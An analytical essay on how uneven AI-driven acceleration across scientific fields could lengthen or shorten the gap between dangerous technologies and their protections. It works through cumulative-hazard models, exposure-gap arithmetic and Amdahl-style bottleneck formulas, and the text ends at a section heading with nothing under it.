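# Uneven acceleration across scientific fields and its effect on cumulative catastrophic risk

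## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up some kinds of research far more than others. A machine that reasons quickly helps a mathematician more than a doctor who must wait two years for the results of a drug trial. The difference matters for catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills a large part of humanity or ruins its future, because dangerous technologies and the protections against them often come from different fields. If AI brings a danger forward by decades and the protection against it by only a few years, the world may be exposed for longer than it would have been without AI. If AI brings the protection forward by more than the danger, the exposure may be shorter or never begin.

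Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because an enemy who cannot find a submarine cannot destroy it in a surprise attack, and so has to expect retaliation. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine a world in which AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, sensing would be roughly where it would otherwise have been in 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have made its first deployment, but detection technology would already be fifty years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's service. Detection depends largely on picking faint signals out of noise, which computers can do, whereas building a quieter submarine takes a shipyard and decades of planning.

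The factor of ten is a supposition, and a country whose submarines could be tracked would have other options. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines easy submarine tracking as a discovery that could have made the Cold War much less stable, and considers the alternatives. Keeping bombers on permanent airborne alert, which the United States tried for a time, was expensive and raised the risk of an accidental attack. Large numbers of hardened silos give their owner the means for a first strike, which alarms the other side. Road-mobile missile launchers were a better option, though the Soviet Union deployed them only in 1985. All of these take a long time to build, and faster progress in sensing would not shorten it.

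Does faster discovery change the total chance of catastrophe, or only its date? In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that if every historical process sped up by the same amount, the same events would happen sooner. The contest between submarines and the sensors that detect them, for example, would have the same outcome at an earlier date. If only one of them sped up, the outcome could differ, and so could the chance of catastrophe.

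A field's speed-up factor is the number of years of ordinary-pace progress it makes in one year with AI. For undersea sensing in the OpenAI scenario, it is ten. Acceleration is uneven when different fields, or different stages of work within one field, have different speed-up factors. A protection is any technology, practice or rule that lowers the hazard from a dangerous technology once it is in use. The exposure gap is the time between the danger becoming available and the protection being in place. If, at the ordinary pace, a danger is forty years away and its protection forty-five, the gap is five years. If both have a speed-up factor of ten, the gap shrinks to six months. If the danger's factor is ten but the protection's is only one and a half, the danger arrives in four years and the protection in thirty, a gap of twenty-six years.

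### Hazard and its total

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At 0.2% a year, a world that has avoided catastrophe so far has a 1 in 500 chance of one in the next year. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. A hazard rate of 0.2% a year for fifty years, and zero afterwards, gives a cumulative risk of 0.1. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes cumulative risk as the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time.

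This total is not itself a probability, since it can exceed one. A total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), because each year's hazard can only strike the worlds that have survived the years before. For small totals the two numbers nearly agree, and 0.1 gives 9.5%. For large ones they part. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on international restraint in AI development, has a baseline scenario with a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. Half of that total, 0.69, would give 50%. Totals add up and probabilities do not, so it is safer to do the arithmetic on the totals and convert at the end. (The 75% is a premise of the scenario; nobody has measured it.)

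A constant hazard rate, however low, adds to the total hazard every year. At 0.1% a year, the probability of catastrophe is 63% after a thousand years and close to certainty after ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-term survival is possible only if the total hazard stays finite, which roughly means that the world must eventually become ever safer. The effect of a speed-up therefore depends on how it changes the whole hazard curve, including the part where the hazard falls, and we can conclude little from a rise in next year's hazard alone.

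State risk builds up with the time that people spend in a dangerous situation. The usual example is an asteroid strike. Without any means of deflection, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A state with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds 0.01 to the total hazard if it lasts ten years and 0.03 if it lasts thirty. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes once with each new development, however fast the developments follow one another. Ten experiments that each carry a 2% chance of disaster carry an 18% chance overall, whether scientists run them in one year or over a century. The distinction seems to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

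A single technology can carry both state risk and step risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research (work that makes AI systems able to do more) and safety research (work that makes them less likely to cause harm). An AI system in use has repeated opportunities to go wrong, so state risk accumulates each month. Training a stronger system is itself dangerous, so step risk accumulates with each gain in capability. Slower capability research spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

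That last clause holds only if nobody learns anything in the meantime. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that scales down every later hazard, including steps. In a worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, one year of such research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a step, points out that postponing it leaves humanity exposed for longer to asteroids, other human-made dangers, and the steps that other technologies bring. The date of a step therefore matters less than how much protective knowledge exists when somebody takes it, which depends on how fast the protective field has been moving.

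Formal models of cumulative risk have mostly set aside uneven acceleration across fields. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who argue that faster technological development usually lowers long-run risk, say that their basic result applies only when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research.

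### Discoveries that are devastating by default

Bostrom's 2019 paper describes the most extreme harm a badly timed discovery could do, which is to destroy civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed), and none has been black (a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it). The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

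That condition is the present one, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold for devastation below extinction, at anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

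Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he considers it luck that these are hard to make. The imagined weapon is dangerous because it is easy to use, and among millions of people with access, some will want to destroy a city. Submarine tracking belongs to a different class in his typology. Only a few states could exploit it, but mutual fear would give even ordinary leaders a reason to strike first. He also describes accidents that nobody foresees, and harms that add up from the small acts of very many people, as with a much worse form of global warming.

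Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The question of cumulative risk needs only a weaker assumption, that some discoveries raise the hazard rate until a protection arrives. This fits Bostrom's description of vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A vulnerability opens with a discovery and closes when a later technology makes it practical to contain the damage, or when the dangerous capability is lost. If no protective technology is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the vulnerability stays open however research is reordered.

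For the rest, the order in which technologies arrive matters. Bostrom argues that even if people will eventually develop every technology they can, a protection should ideally come before the thing it protects against. Failing that, the gap should be as short as possible, so that other measures (or luck) can fill it. This is the reasoning behind differential technology development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies or delaying dangerous ones so that protection comes first. Bostrom first stated it in 2002, under the name differential technological development.

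Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, gives reasons to doubt that protection comes first when nobody intervenes. His lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) models the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. Developers of dangerous capability gain profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and people not yet born, who pay nothing for it. This argument about incentives would hold without AI. Unequal speed-up factors could widen or offset the imbalance, depending on which stock they favour.

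### The forecast of a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who write for the research organisation Forethought, made the best-known estimate of how much AI might speed up technological progress in March 2025. They think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century of progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, in less than ten years. Their forecast extrapolates from trends in computing and does not measure scientific output.

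Their reasoning starts from research effort, which grows by about 4% a year among humans. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, and estimate that it grows at least 25-fold a year. This is because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it matches that of human researchers, which they expect within two decades and possibly much sooner, total research effort will grow at close to AI's rate.

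Progress grows more slowly than research effort because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. When the model includes both effects, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, close to doubling every year. In the conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI does not help improve itself, effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-millionfold over the decade, and yields more than three hundred years of progress.

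This reasoning treats research as pure thought, but the paper concedes that research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and human trials, which do not multiply along with the models. To allow for this, it raises the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, a margin it assumes rather than derives. It also predicts that abundant thought will improve the design of each experiment, and that simulation will replace some experiments altogether in fields such as materials science and synthetic biology.

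*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines overall progress as an average, so a century of progress in a decade could happen with none at all in medicine or high-energy particle physics, provided that mathematics, computer science and the simulation-heavy sciences moved fast enough. This definition successfully defends the headline figure, but it also makes the figure a poor guide to safety. If three fields in ten sped up by a factor of thirty and the other seven by a factor of about 1.4, the average would be ten, and a danger from the first group could arrive long before a protection from the second.

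MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring the largest gains in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where experiments are expensive or slow, as in particle physics and drug development. These slower fields have a bottleneck, a stage of research or deployment that AI speeds up little and that therefore sets the overall pace. The division can shift, because some work moves into the fast group whenever a good simulation can replace an experiment. Both groups include protective work. Drug development, in the slow group, is one of the main defences against natural and engineered disease, while computational biology, in the fast group, could help both attackers and defenders.

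### Discovery, deployment and decision

So far "research" has meant the whole process from an idea to its effects on the world, but a speed-up can affect three parts of that process differently. Discovery is finding out that something works and how. Deployment is making it, distributing it and fitting it into practice. Human decision is judging what to do about it, such as whether to approve a medicine or how to respond in a military crisis.

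Deployment often lags behind discovery. Several of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed called adoption the decisive factor in the military use of AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb new technology to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The Columbia-class submarines show the same lag, since it is hard to incorporate a finding made in 2035 into a design that the navy settled years before.

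Decision-making can lag even when discovery and production are ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to slow judgement, and illustrate this by imagining people going through a century of change while awake for under two hours a day. They also cite a case from 2020, when advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results, despite the pandemic. They suggest that the delay may be partly due to a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

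Dangers and protections depend on discovery, deployment and decision to different degrees. In Bostrom's story of the glass and the battery, the danger comes almost entirely from discovery, because the materials are already in every household and one willing person is enough to act. The defence would need laws, surveillance and the removal of common materials, which are all matters of deployment and decision. For a danger of that kind, even an equal speed-up of discovery on both sides would favour the attacker. Submarine tracking is less lopsided. A navy that learned how to find submarines would still have to build the sensors, place them across an ocean and trust them enough to act on their readings, and its rival could use those years to move its missiles elsewhere.

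## When a speed-up changes total risk and when it only moves dates

A speed-up that reaches every field equally can still change the total chance of catastrophe, because some dangers add risk for as long as they last, and faster progress gets the world past them sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner built their model around this point, starting with an equal speed-up. The cases where their result fails indicate what an unequal speed-up could do.

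### Faster movement along a fixed path

In the simplest version of the model, a single number, A, represents the state of technology, and the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on A. Each level of A has its own dangers and protections. For example, one level might combine a widespread ability to engineer pathogens with whatever vaccines and quarantine methods exist by then. Technology passes through every level in a fixed order, and only the speed can vary.

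The risk at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time the world spends there. If dA/dt is the speed of progress, a small step dA takes a time of dA divided by that speed. Adding up the steps from the present level onwards gives

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

If the annual risk doesn't depend on speed, the risk added by a given stretch of progress is inversely proportional to how fast the world covers it. At 0.2% a year, a stretch that takes fifty years adds 0.1 to the total, but covering it in five years adds 0.01.

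Such an acceleration can make next year more dangerous and still lower total risk. If the hazard is currently rising with technology, the speed-up brings the higher rates forward, so people living through it might well think it a mistake. The total falls because the world also spends less time at each level of technology. In the extreme case, technology jumps ahead by ten years overnight, which removes ten years from the hazard curve and brings everything after them forward. A boom that later collapses can raise the total, because it exposes the world to a more advanced level of technology for a while and then returns it to its old path with all the old risks still to come.

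The argument matters only if the total hazard is finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at either speed, and a temporary acceleration only makes it happen sooner. A permanent acceleration can sometimes turn an infinite total into a finite one. Permanent stagnation makes the total infinite, because the hazard rate stays forever at whatever positive level it had when progress stopped. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. If such shocks recurred enough times, one of those centuries would presumably end in catastrophe.

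In a model of step risk that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016, and that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "Russian roulette", each new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster. The hazard rate is then proportional to dA/dt, which cancels the dA/dt in the denominator, so speed does not affect the total risk. Stopping partway through the experiments lowers the risk because the later ones never happen, but running the same experiments more slowly does not.

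The benefit of an equal speed-up depends on the assumption that each level of technology has a fixed hazard per calendar year. Aschenbrenner, writing as leopold (2019), posted a preliminary version of the argument, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter, riceissa, suspected that faster growth would compress the hazard curve in time but also raise it, leaving the area beneath it about the same. The commenter compared this to choosing whether to walk or run through rain. In falling rain, a runner spends less time outside and collects less water from above, as with state risk. If the drops hung motionless, a walker and a runner would sweep up the same number, as with step risk.

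Trammell accepted, in a reply below leopold's post, that the hazard also depends on "experiments that might go wrong". He guessed that most of the present hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If the hazard were 1% a century, he suggested, halting growth might lower it to 0.8%. He also pointed out that much higher estimates for this century, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's, mostly reflect developments still to come. His guess is plausible for 2020, when he made it. It is less helpful for a decade in which AI brings many new technologies at once, because the mix of existing dangers and risky experiments could then be quite different from today's.

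### What richer societies would pay for safety

The model so far gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that, if progress has so far made the world more dangerous, anyone who sped it up expecting the hazard to fall later would be acting on "blind hope". They expect it to fall because richer societies buy more safety.

They add a planner who decides what share, x, of possible consumption people keep. The rest goes to protection, which includes services such as pandemic detection and the income people forgo when a government bans a risky process. In their worked example, the hazard rate is proportional to A·x², where A is the level of technology. If technology doubles and people keep the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep the same amount of consumption instead, the share and the hazard both halve. Progress therefore makes the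 world more dangerous by default, but it also lets people be safer without consuming less than before.

Whether people take up that option depends on how much they value further consumption. While they are poor, they value it highly, and the planner adopts risky technologies as they become available. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, and at some point the planner starts to pay for protection. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve on which pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

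In the model, civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises. The parameter γ measures how quickly it falls, and it must be greater than 1. At γ = 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and above 1 it is worth less to the rich person. At exactly 1, the planner lowers the hazard only in proportion to 1/t, so the cumulative hazard still grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take from the macroeconomic literature.

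Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of survival from now on is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to read, so the numbers are only illustrative. Even so, the gain is small compared with the simulation's 35% chance of catastrophe, partly because the leap skips ten years of fairly low hazard without removing the peak.

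When people expect an acceleration in growth, they also have reason to be more careful before any of the new wealth arrives, because the future is worth more to them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off in the 2019 version as higher risk in each year but for fewer years.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a standstill in growth is not safe if any risky technology already exists, though economists had usually assumed it was perfectly safe. Growth can lower risk both by speeding up technical solutions and by making people willing to pay for safety. The growth rate that minimises cumulative risk is therefore typically positive, and it "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business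 newsletter, the safest rate becomes finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

This result does not support speeding up growth in every case, because where a safest rate exists, growth can be too fast as well as too slow. The theorem does not establish whether a century of progress in a decade would be above or below that rate. It also applies only to growth as a whole and does not address which technologies grow fastest.

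Most criticism of the 2019 version was about the planner. Carl Shulman, in a comment reposted under leopold's announcement, complained that treating policy as one collective decision by the whole world was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would never have built nuclear weapons, and would have used the warning from earlier coronaviruses such as SARS to stop COVID-19 at the start. Real governments each represent a small part of humanity, and politicians think about their terms of office. Shulman's most damaging point is that a country afraid of conquest will pay for dangerous weapons however rich it is, so growth alone does not move it towards safety.

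Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports related doubts from the philosopher David Thorstad: technology may drive the risk more than consumption does, extra safety labour may not be enough to contain it, and actual policy may be far from optimal. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add a difficulty particular to AI. Wealth could fail to buy safety because countries do not coordinate, or because the values of a powerful AI system become fixed before anyone recognises the risk.

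Trammell and Aschenbrenner had conceded much of this by 2024. They say that poor policy can reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, and they cite an argument by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that present policy is far from optimal. They also warn against reading their paper as a case against regulation, since growth lowers risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. But they maintain that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is bad enough, and lasts long enough, to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner.

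That last condition is hard for a pessimist to meet over several centuries, but much easier over a few decades. The graphs in the 2019 draft covered hundreds of years, and riceissa observed that the faster world was more dangerous for the first hundred. Another commenter in the thread, Alex HT, broadly defended the model but agreed that the long-run benefits might never materialise if advanced AI arrived within fifty to a hundred years. Faster growth does little to reduce a danger that arrives before the extra wealth has been spent on protection.

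### When protection keeps its own schedule

All of these versions let the speed-up reach protection, either directly or through wealth. To show what happens otherwise, Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a limiting case in which it does not reach protection at all. The hazard rate at time t is

A(t) · (1 + t)^(−2), with A(t) = (1 + t)^k.

In this model, more advanced technology is always more dangerous. The factor (1 + t)^(−2) represents policies and tools that improve steadily with time, and accelerating technology does not make them improve faster. The exponent k sets how fast technology's contribution to the hazard grows. For k below 1, the area under the hazard curve is 1/(1 − k).

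With k = 0.5, the total is 2 and civilisation has a 13.5% chance of surviving. With k = 0.8, the total is 5 and the chance is 0.7%. If k is 1 or more, the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain.

When k = 1, the hazard rate falls forever as 1/(1 + t), but too slowly to leave any lasting chance of survival. If t counts centuries, the chance of surviving until t is also 1/(1 + t), which is a half after one century, a tenth after nine, and approaches zero as t grows. Checking only that conditions are improving would therefore not reveal the problem.

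Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the exponent k, but the same formula can also include speed-up factors. With k = 0.5, cumulative hazard at the ordinary pace is 2, which gives a 13.5% chance of survival. If danger and protection both go ten times as fast, the hazard curve is compressed into a tenth of the time, so cumulative hazard falls to 0.2 and the chance of survival rises to 82%. If only danger speeds up, so that A(t) = (1 + 10t)^0.5, cumulative hazard rises to about 5.2 and the chance of survival drops to 0.6%. If only protection speeds up, cumulative hazard is about 0.12 and the chance of survival is 89%, slightly better than when both speed up.

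The formula is deliberately one of two extremes. In the other, policy responds to technology as well as possible. Real protections lie between the two. A treaty takes about as long to negotiate however fast research moves, but the laboratories that produce a pathogen may also produce a better mask filter.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two competing AI firms, makes a similar distinction. Risk depends on how far the more capable firm's system is above a safety threshold, which moves independently. A firm that stays level with the threshold creates no risk, but one that has overshot it goes on creating risk even if it stops all development, because the system it has already built remains above the threshold. The case for slowing down is stronger here than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, where slowing down would also slow protection. How much a slower pace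 reduces risk depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats as the main unknown.

### An illustration with two dates

The same effects appear in a simpler calculation with a single danger. Suppose that at the ordinary pace the danger arrives in year 20 and its protection in year 25. The hazard rate is 1% a year while the danger is present without its protection, and zero otherwise. These figures are not forecasts.

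At the ordinary pace, the exposure gap is five years, the total hazard is 0.05, and the probability of catastrophe is 4.9%. The table shows how these figures change with the speed-up factor. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that attacks and accidents also become ten times as frequent, which raises the hazard rate during the gap to 10% a year.

| Danger's speed-up | Protection's speed-up | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Exposure gap | Probability at 1% a year | Probability at 10% a year |
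|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | year 20 | year 25 | 5 years | 4.9% | – |
| 10 | 10 | year 2 | year 2.5 | 6 months | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 2 | year 2 | year 12.5 | 10.5 years | 10% | 65% |
| 10 | 3.6 | year 2 | year 7 | 5 years | 4.9% | 39% |
| 10 | 12.5 | year 2 | year 2 | none | 0% | 0% |

With the hazard at 1% a year, an equal tenfold speed-up cuts the probability of catastrophe by about nine tenths. If protection speeds up only twofold while the danger still speeds up tenfold, the probability doubles. The world is then worse off even though protection arrives twelve and a half years earlier than it would have without AI, which anyone looking at that field alone would count as a success.

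Protection does not have to match the danger to prevent this. The gap stays at five years if protection arrives by year 7, and 25 divided by 7 is about 3.6. The general rule, for a danger due in year D and a protection due in year P, is that the gap is unchanged when

protection's speed-up = P / (P − D + D/d),

where d is the danger's speed-up factor. Anything above this value shortens the gap, and anything below lengthens it.

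In the example, the break-even factor never exceeds 5, however fast the danger moves, because even if the danger appeared tomorrow, protection within five years would leave the world no more exposed than before. When the original gap is narrower, protection has to keep up more closely. If protection were due in year 21 instead of year 25, it would have to go seven times as fast to hold the gap at one year. An uneven speed-up can therefore add more risk in a world where danger and protection would have arrived almost together than in one that would have been exposed for a long time anyway.

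Suppose instead that protection would have arrived after 20 years and the danger after 25, so that at the ordinary pace the world would never be exposed. If the danger comes ten times faster and protection twice as fast, the danger arrives after 2.5 years and protection after 10. The world is then exposed for 7.5 years, with about a 7% probability of catastrophe. Protection would have to come at least 8 times faster to arrive no later than the danger.

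### Which clock the hazard follows

In the last column of the table, attacks and accidents also come ten times as often, and the equal speed-up returns the probability to 4.9%. Six months at 10% a year carries the same total risk as five years at 1%, so the speed-up only moves the date. To break even, protection then has to match the danger's factor of ten. A factor of 3.6, which was enough before, leaves a probability of 39%.

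Whether a speed-up changes total risk or only moves dates depends on what triggers the catastrophe. Some triggers need not become more frequent when research gets faster, such as diplomatic crises between nuclear powers or the emergence of people who want to commit mass murder. For these, a shorter gap means fewer chances for something to go wrong. Other triggers increase with the amount of research or other automated activity. If automated laboratories run ten times as many risky experiments a year, or automated systems make ten times as many attempts to break into something, then six months contain as many chances as five years used to.

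Most dangers probably have both kinds of trigger. An engineered pathogen might escape from one of many fast-moving laboratories, or a fanatic might release it. The equal speed-up would leave the risk of escape unchanged but lower the risk from fanatics, whose number changes slowly. This is a smaller version of the dispute between riceissa and Trammell, and the answer need not be the same for every technology.

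In the uneven case, where the danger speeds up by a factor of ten and protection by a factor of two, the probability rises in both columns. It doubles to 10% or rises to 65%, depending on which clock the hazard follows.

### Protection that starts when the danger appears

Work on many protections can begin only when the danger appears. Nobody can write a patch for a software flaw that nobody has found, or test a vaccine against a virus that does not yet exist. The illustration leaves out these cases because it treats the date of protection as independent of when the danger arrives, as if people had been working towards it for years beforehand.

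Suppose that such a reactive protection takes five years at the ordinary pace. The gap is again five years and the probability again 4.9%. The danger's speed-up factor no longer affects the gap, because an earlier danger also starts the response earlier. The gap is five years divided by protection's speed-up factor. If the danger speeds up by a factor of ten and protection by a factor of two, the gap is two and a half years, and at 1% a year the probability falls to 2.5%. The same factors doubled the probability when protection kept to a schedule.

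The difference between reactive and scheduled protection is greatest when AI does not speed up protection at all (a factor of 1). Reactive protection then still leaves a five-year gap, which only moves to an earlier date. Scheduled protection still arrives in year 25, so if the danger now arrives in year 2, the world is exposed for 23 years, with a probability of catastrophe of about 21%. How much an uneven speed-up matters for a given danger therefore depends on what sets the starting date of the protection, as well as on how quickly each field is moving.

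Even for a single danger, if attacks and accidents come ten times as often too, the probability of one during the two-and-a-half-year gap is 22%. Reactive protection must then become ten times as fast to keep total risk from rising. The calculation also assumes that the hazard is spread evenly over the gap. Some dangers may be greatest in the first weeks, when only the attacker understands what has become possible, and a faster response does little to reduce the risk in those weeks.

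Many protections are also only partly reactive. Developers can't make a vaccine until the virus appears, but factories, trial sites and regulatory procedures can be ready beforehand if somebody builds them on a schedule. If the danger arrives before they are ready, the response will start late, and its theoretical speed-up factor will be a poor guide to how long people wait.

### When dangers arrive faster than responders can work

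If AI accelerates discovery in general, it is optimistic to assume that the world faces only one unprotected danger at a time. The average number of unprotected dangers at any moment is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the delay before protection against each one is in place. With one danger a decade and a delay of five years, the average is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the world is exposed about half the time. If dangers arrive ten times as often and responders work twice as fast, the average rises to 1 × 2.5 = 2.5, although each danger remains unprotected for only half as long as before.

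The hazard rate in this faster world is five times as high, but its cumulative risk may still be lower. Suppose there are ten such dangers, each with a hazard rate of 1% a year while it is open. At the ordinary pace, they arrive over a century and add 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, which gives a 39% probability of catastrophe. At the faster pace, they arrive within a decade and add 0.25, which gives 22%. Someone living in that decade would be alarmed, and would be right that the risk each year was higher but wrong to conclude that the total risk was too, like the people in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accelerating world.

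The improvement depends on responders being able to deal with two or three dangers as quickly as with one. Suppose instead that a single team of specialists, or a single agency, has to deal with the dangers one at a time. At the ordinary pace this makes no difference, since the team finishes with each danger five years before the next one arrives. At the faster pace a new danger arrives every year and each takes two and a half years of work, so a queue forms. The tenth danger arrives nine years after the first and has no protection for another sixteen years, until year 25. The ten dangers are open for a total of 92.5 years instead of 25, so the total hazard is 0.925 and the probability of catastrophe is 60%.

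The same doubling of response speed can lower the probability from 39% to 22% or raise it to 60%, depending on whether the responders have spare capacity. To break even over ten dangers, the single team would have to work about 2.9 times as fast as its ordinary pace. If the dangers kept coming at one a year, it would have to work five times as fast to stop the queue from growing indefinitely.

Responders are not necessarily overloaded when new capabilities arrive faster than they can respond to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential changes in deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess each change and respond adequately. Even when the interval is shorter, some changes may never join the queue in the calculation above, because existing restrictions already cover the new behaviour or developers hold the system back until its controls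 are ready. The size of each change and the existing margin of safety also matter.

Some protections also cover many dangers at a single cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for signs of a new disease, which lowers the risk from every relevant biological experiment by the same proportion, whether two are under way or twenty. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. If the number of experiments grows tenfold, monitoring costs about the same, while safety equipment costs ten times as much.

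## What limits how much AI can speed up a field

A field's bottlenecks, such as the time cells take to grow, limit its speed-up factor. The limit depends mainly on the share of a project's time that the bottlenecks take up.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a project takes a time T at the ordinary pace, and that stage i accounts for a share fᵢ of it. If AI makes that stage sᵢ times as fast, the stage takes fᵢT/sᵢ. Adding up the stages gives the new duration, and dividing the old duration by the new one gives

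speed-up = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ).

If AI speeds up only one stage, which takes a share f of the project's time, the whole project can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), however fast the AI is. This special case is Amdahl's law, which was introduced in 1967 to describe how much extra processors help a program when part of it has to run in sequence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, applies the law to a project in which writing the candidate design takes a fifth of the time. Making that stage twenty times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.235, close to the limit of 1.25. The one-fifth share is an assumption for the example, and real projects run some of their stages in parallel.

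*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates that very advanced AI could speed up cognitive tasks in biomedical research 100-fold and physical tasks 25-fold. The table combines these two upper limits with invented shares of project time.

| Cognitive work | Physical work | Time that nothing can shorten | Speed-up of the whole |
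|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none | 40 |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 8.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.95 |

When half of a field's research time is fixed, removing these ceilings so that the rest takes no time would raise the overall speedup only from 1.95 times to 2. When a tenth is fixed, removing them would raise it from 8.2 to 10, but keeping them and cutting the fixed share to a twentieth would raise it to 13.6. Once AI is fast, a field gains more from finding a way around its slow stage than from faster AI.

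The formula assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of work at every stage. In practice, more of one kind of work can sometimes make up for less of another, as when better predictions allow a laboratory to run fewer experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) refers to how hard such substitution is as the strength of bottlenecks. He treats it as one of three features that determine how much AI accelerates a field. The other two are the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

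*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a formula that covers both the share of tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. Suppose that AI performs a share α of research tasks with unlimited labour, and that L human researchers concentrate on the rest. Research capacity then cannot exceed

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ, which here lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At σ = 0 the limit is L/(1 − α), as in Amdahl's law. If AI performs nine tenths of the tasks, that is a tenfold increase. At σ = 0.5 the same nine tenths allow a hundredfold increase.

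A forecast that specifies only how much of a field AI will automate leaves the speed-up very uncertain, because the speed-up also depends on how much the remaining tasks slow the field. That effect is hard to estimate even for AI research, where companies have detailed records of their own work. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, reports a lack of data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly these would hold back progress.

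### The evidence behind the biomedical ceilings

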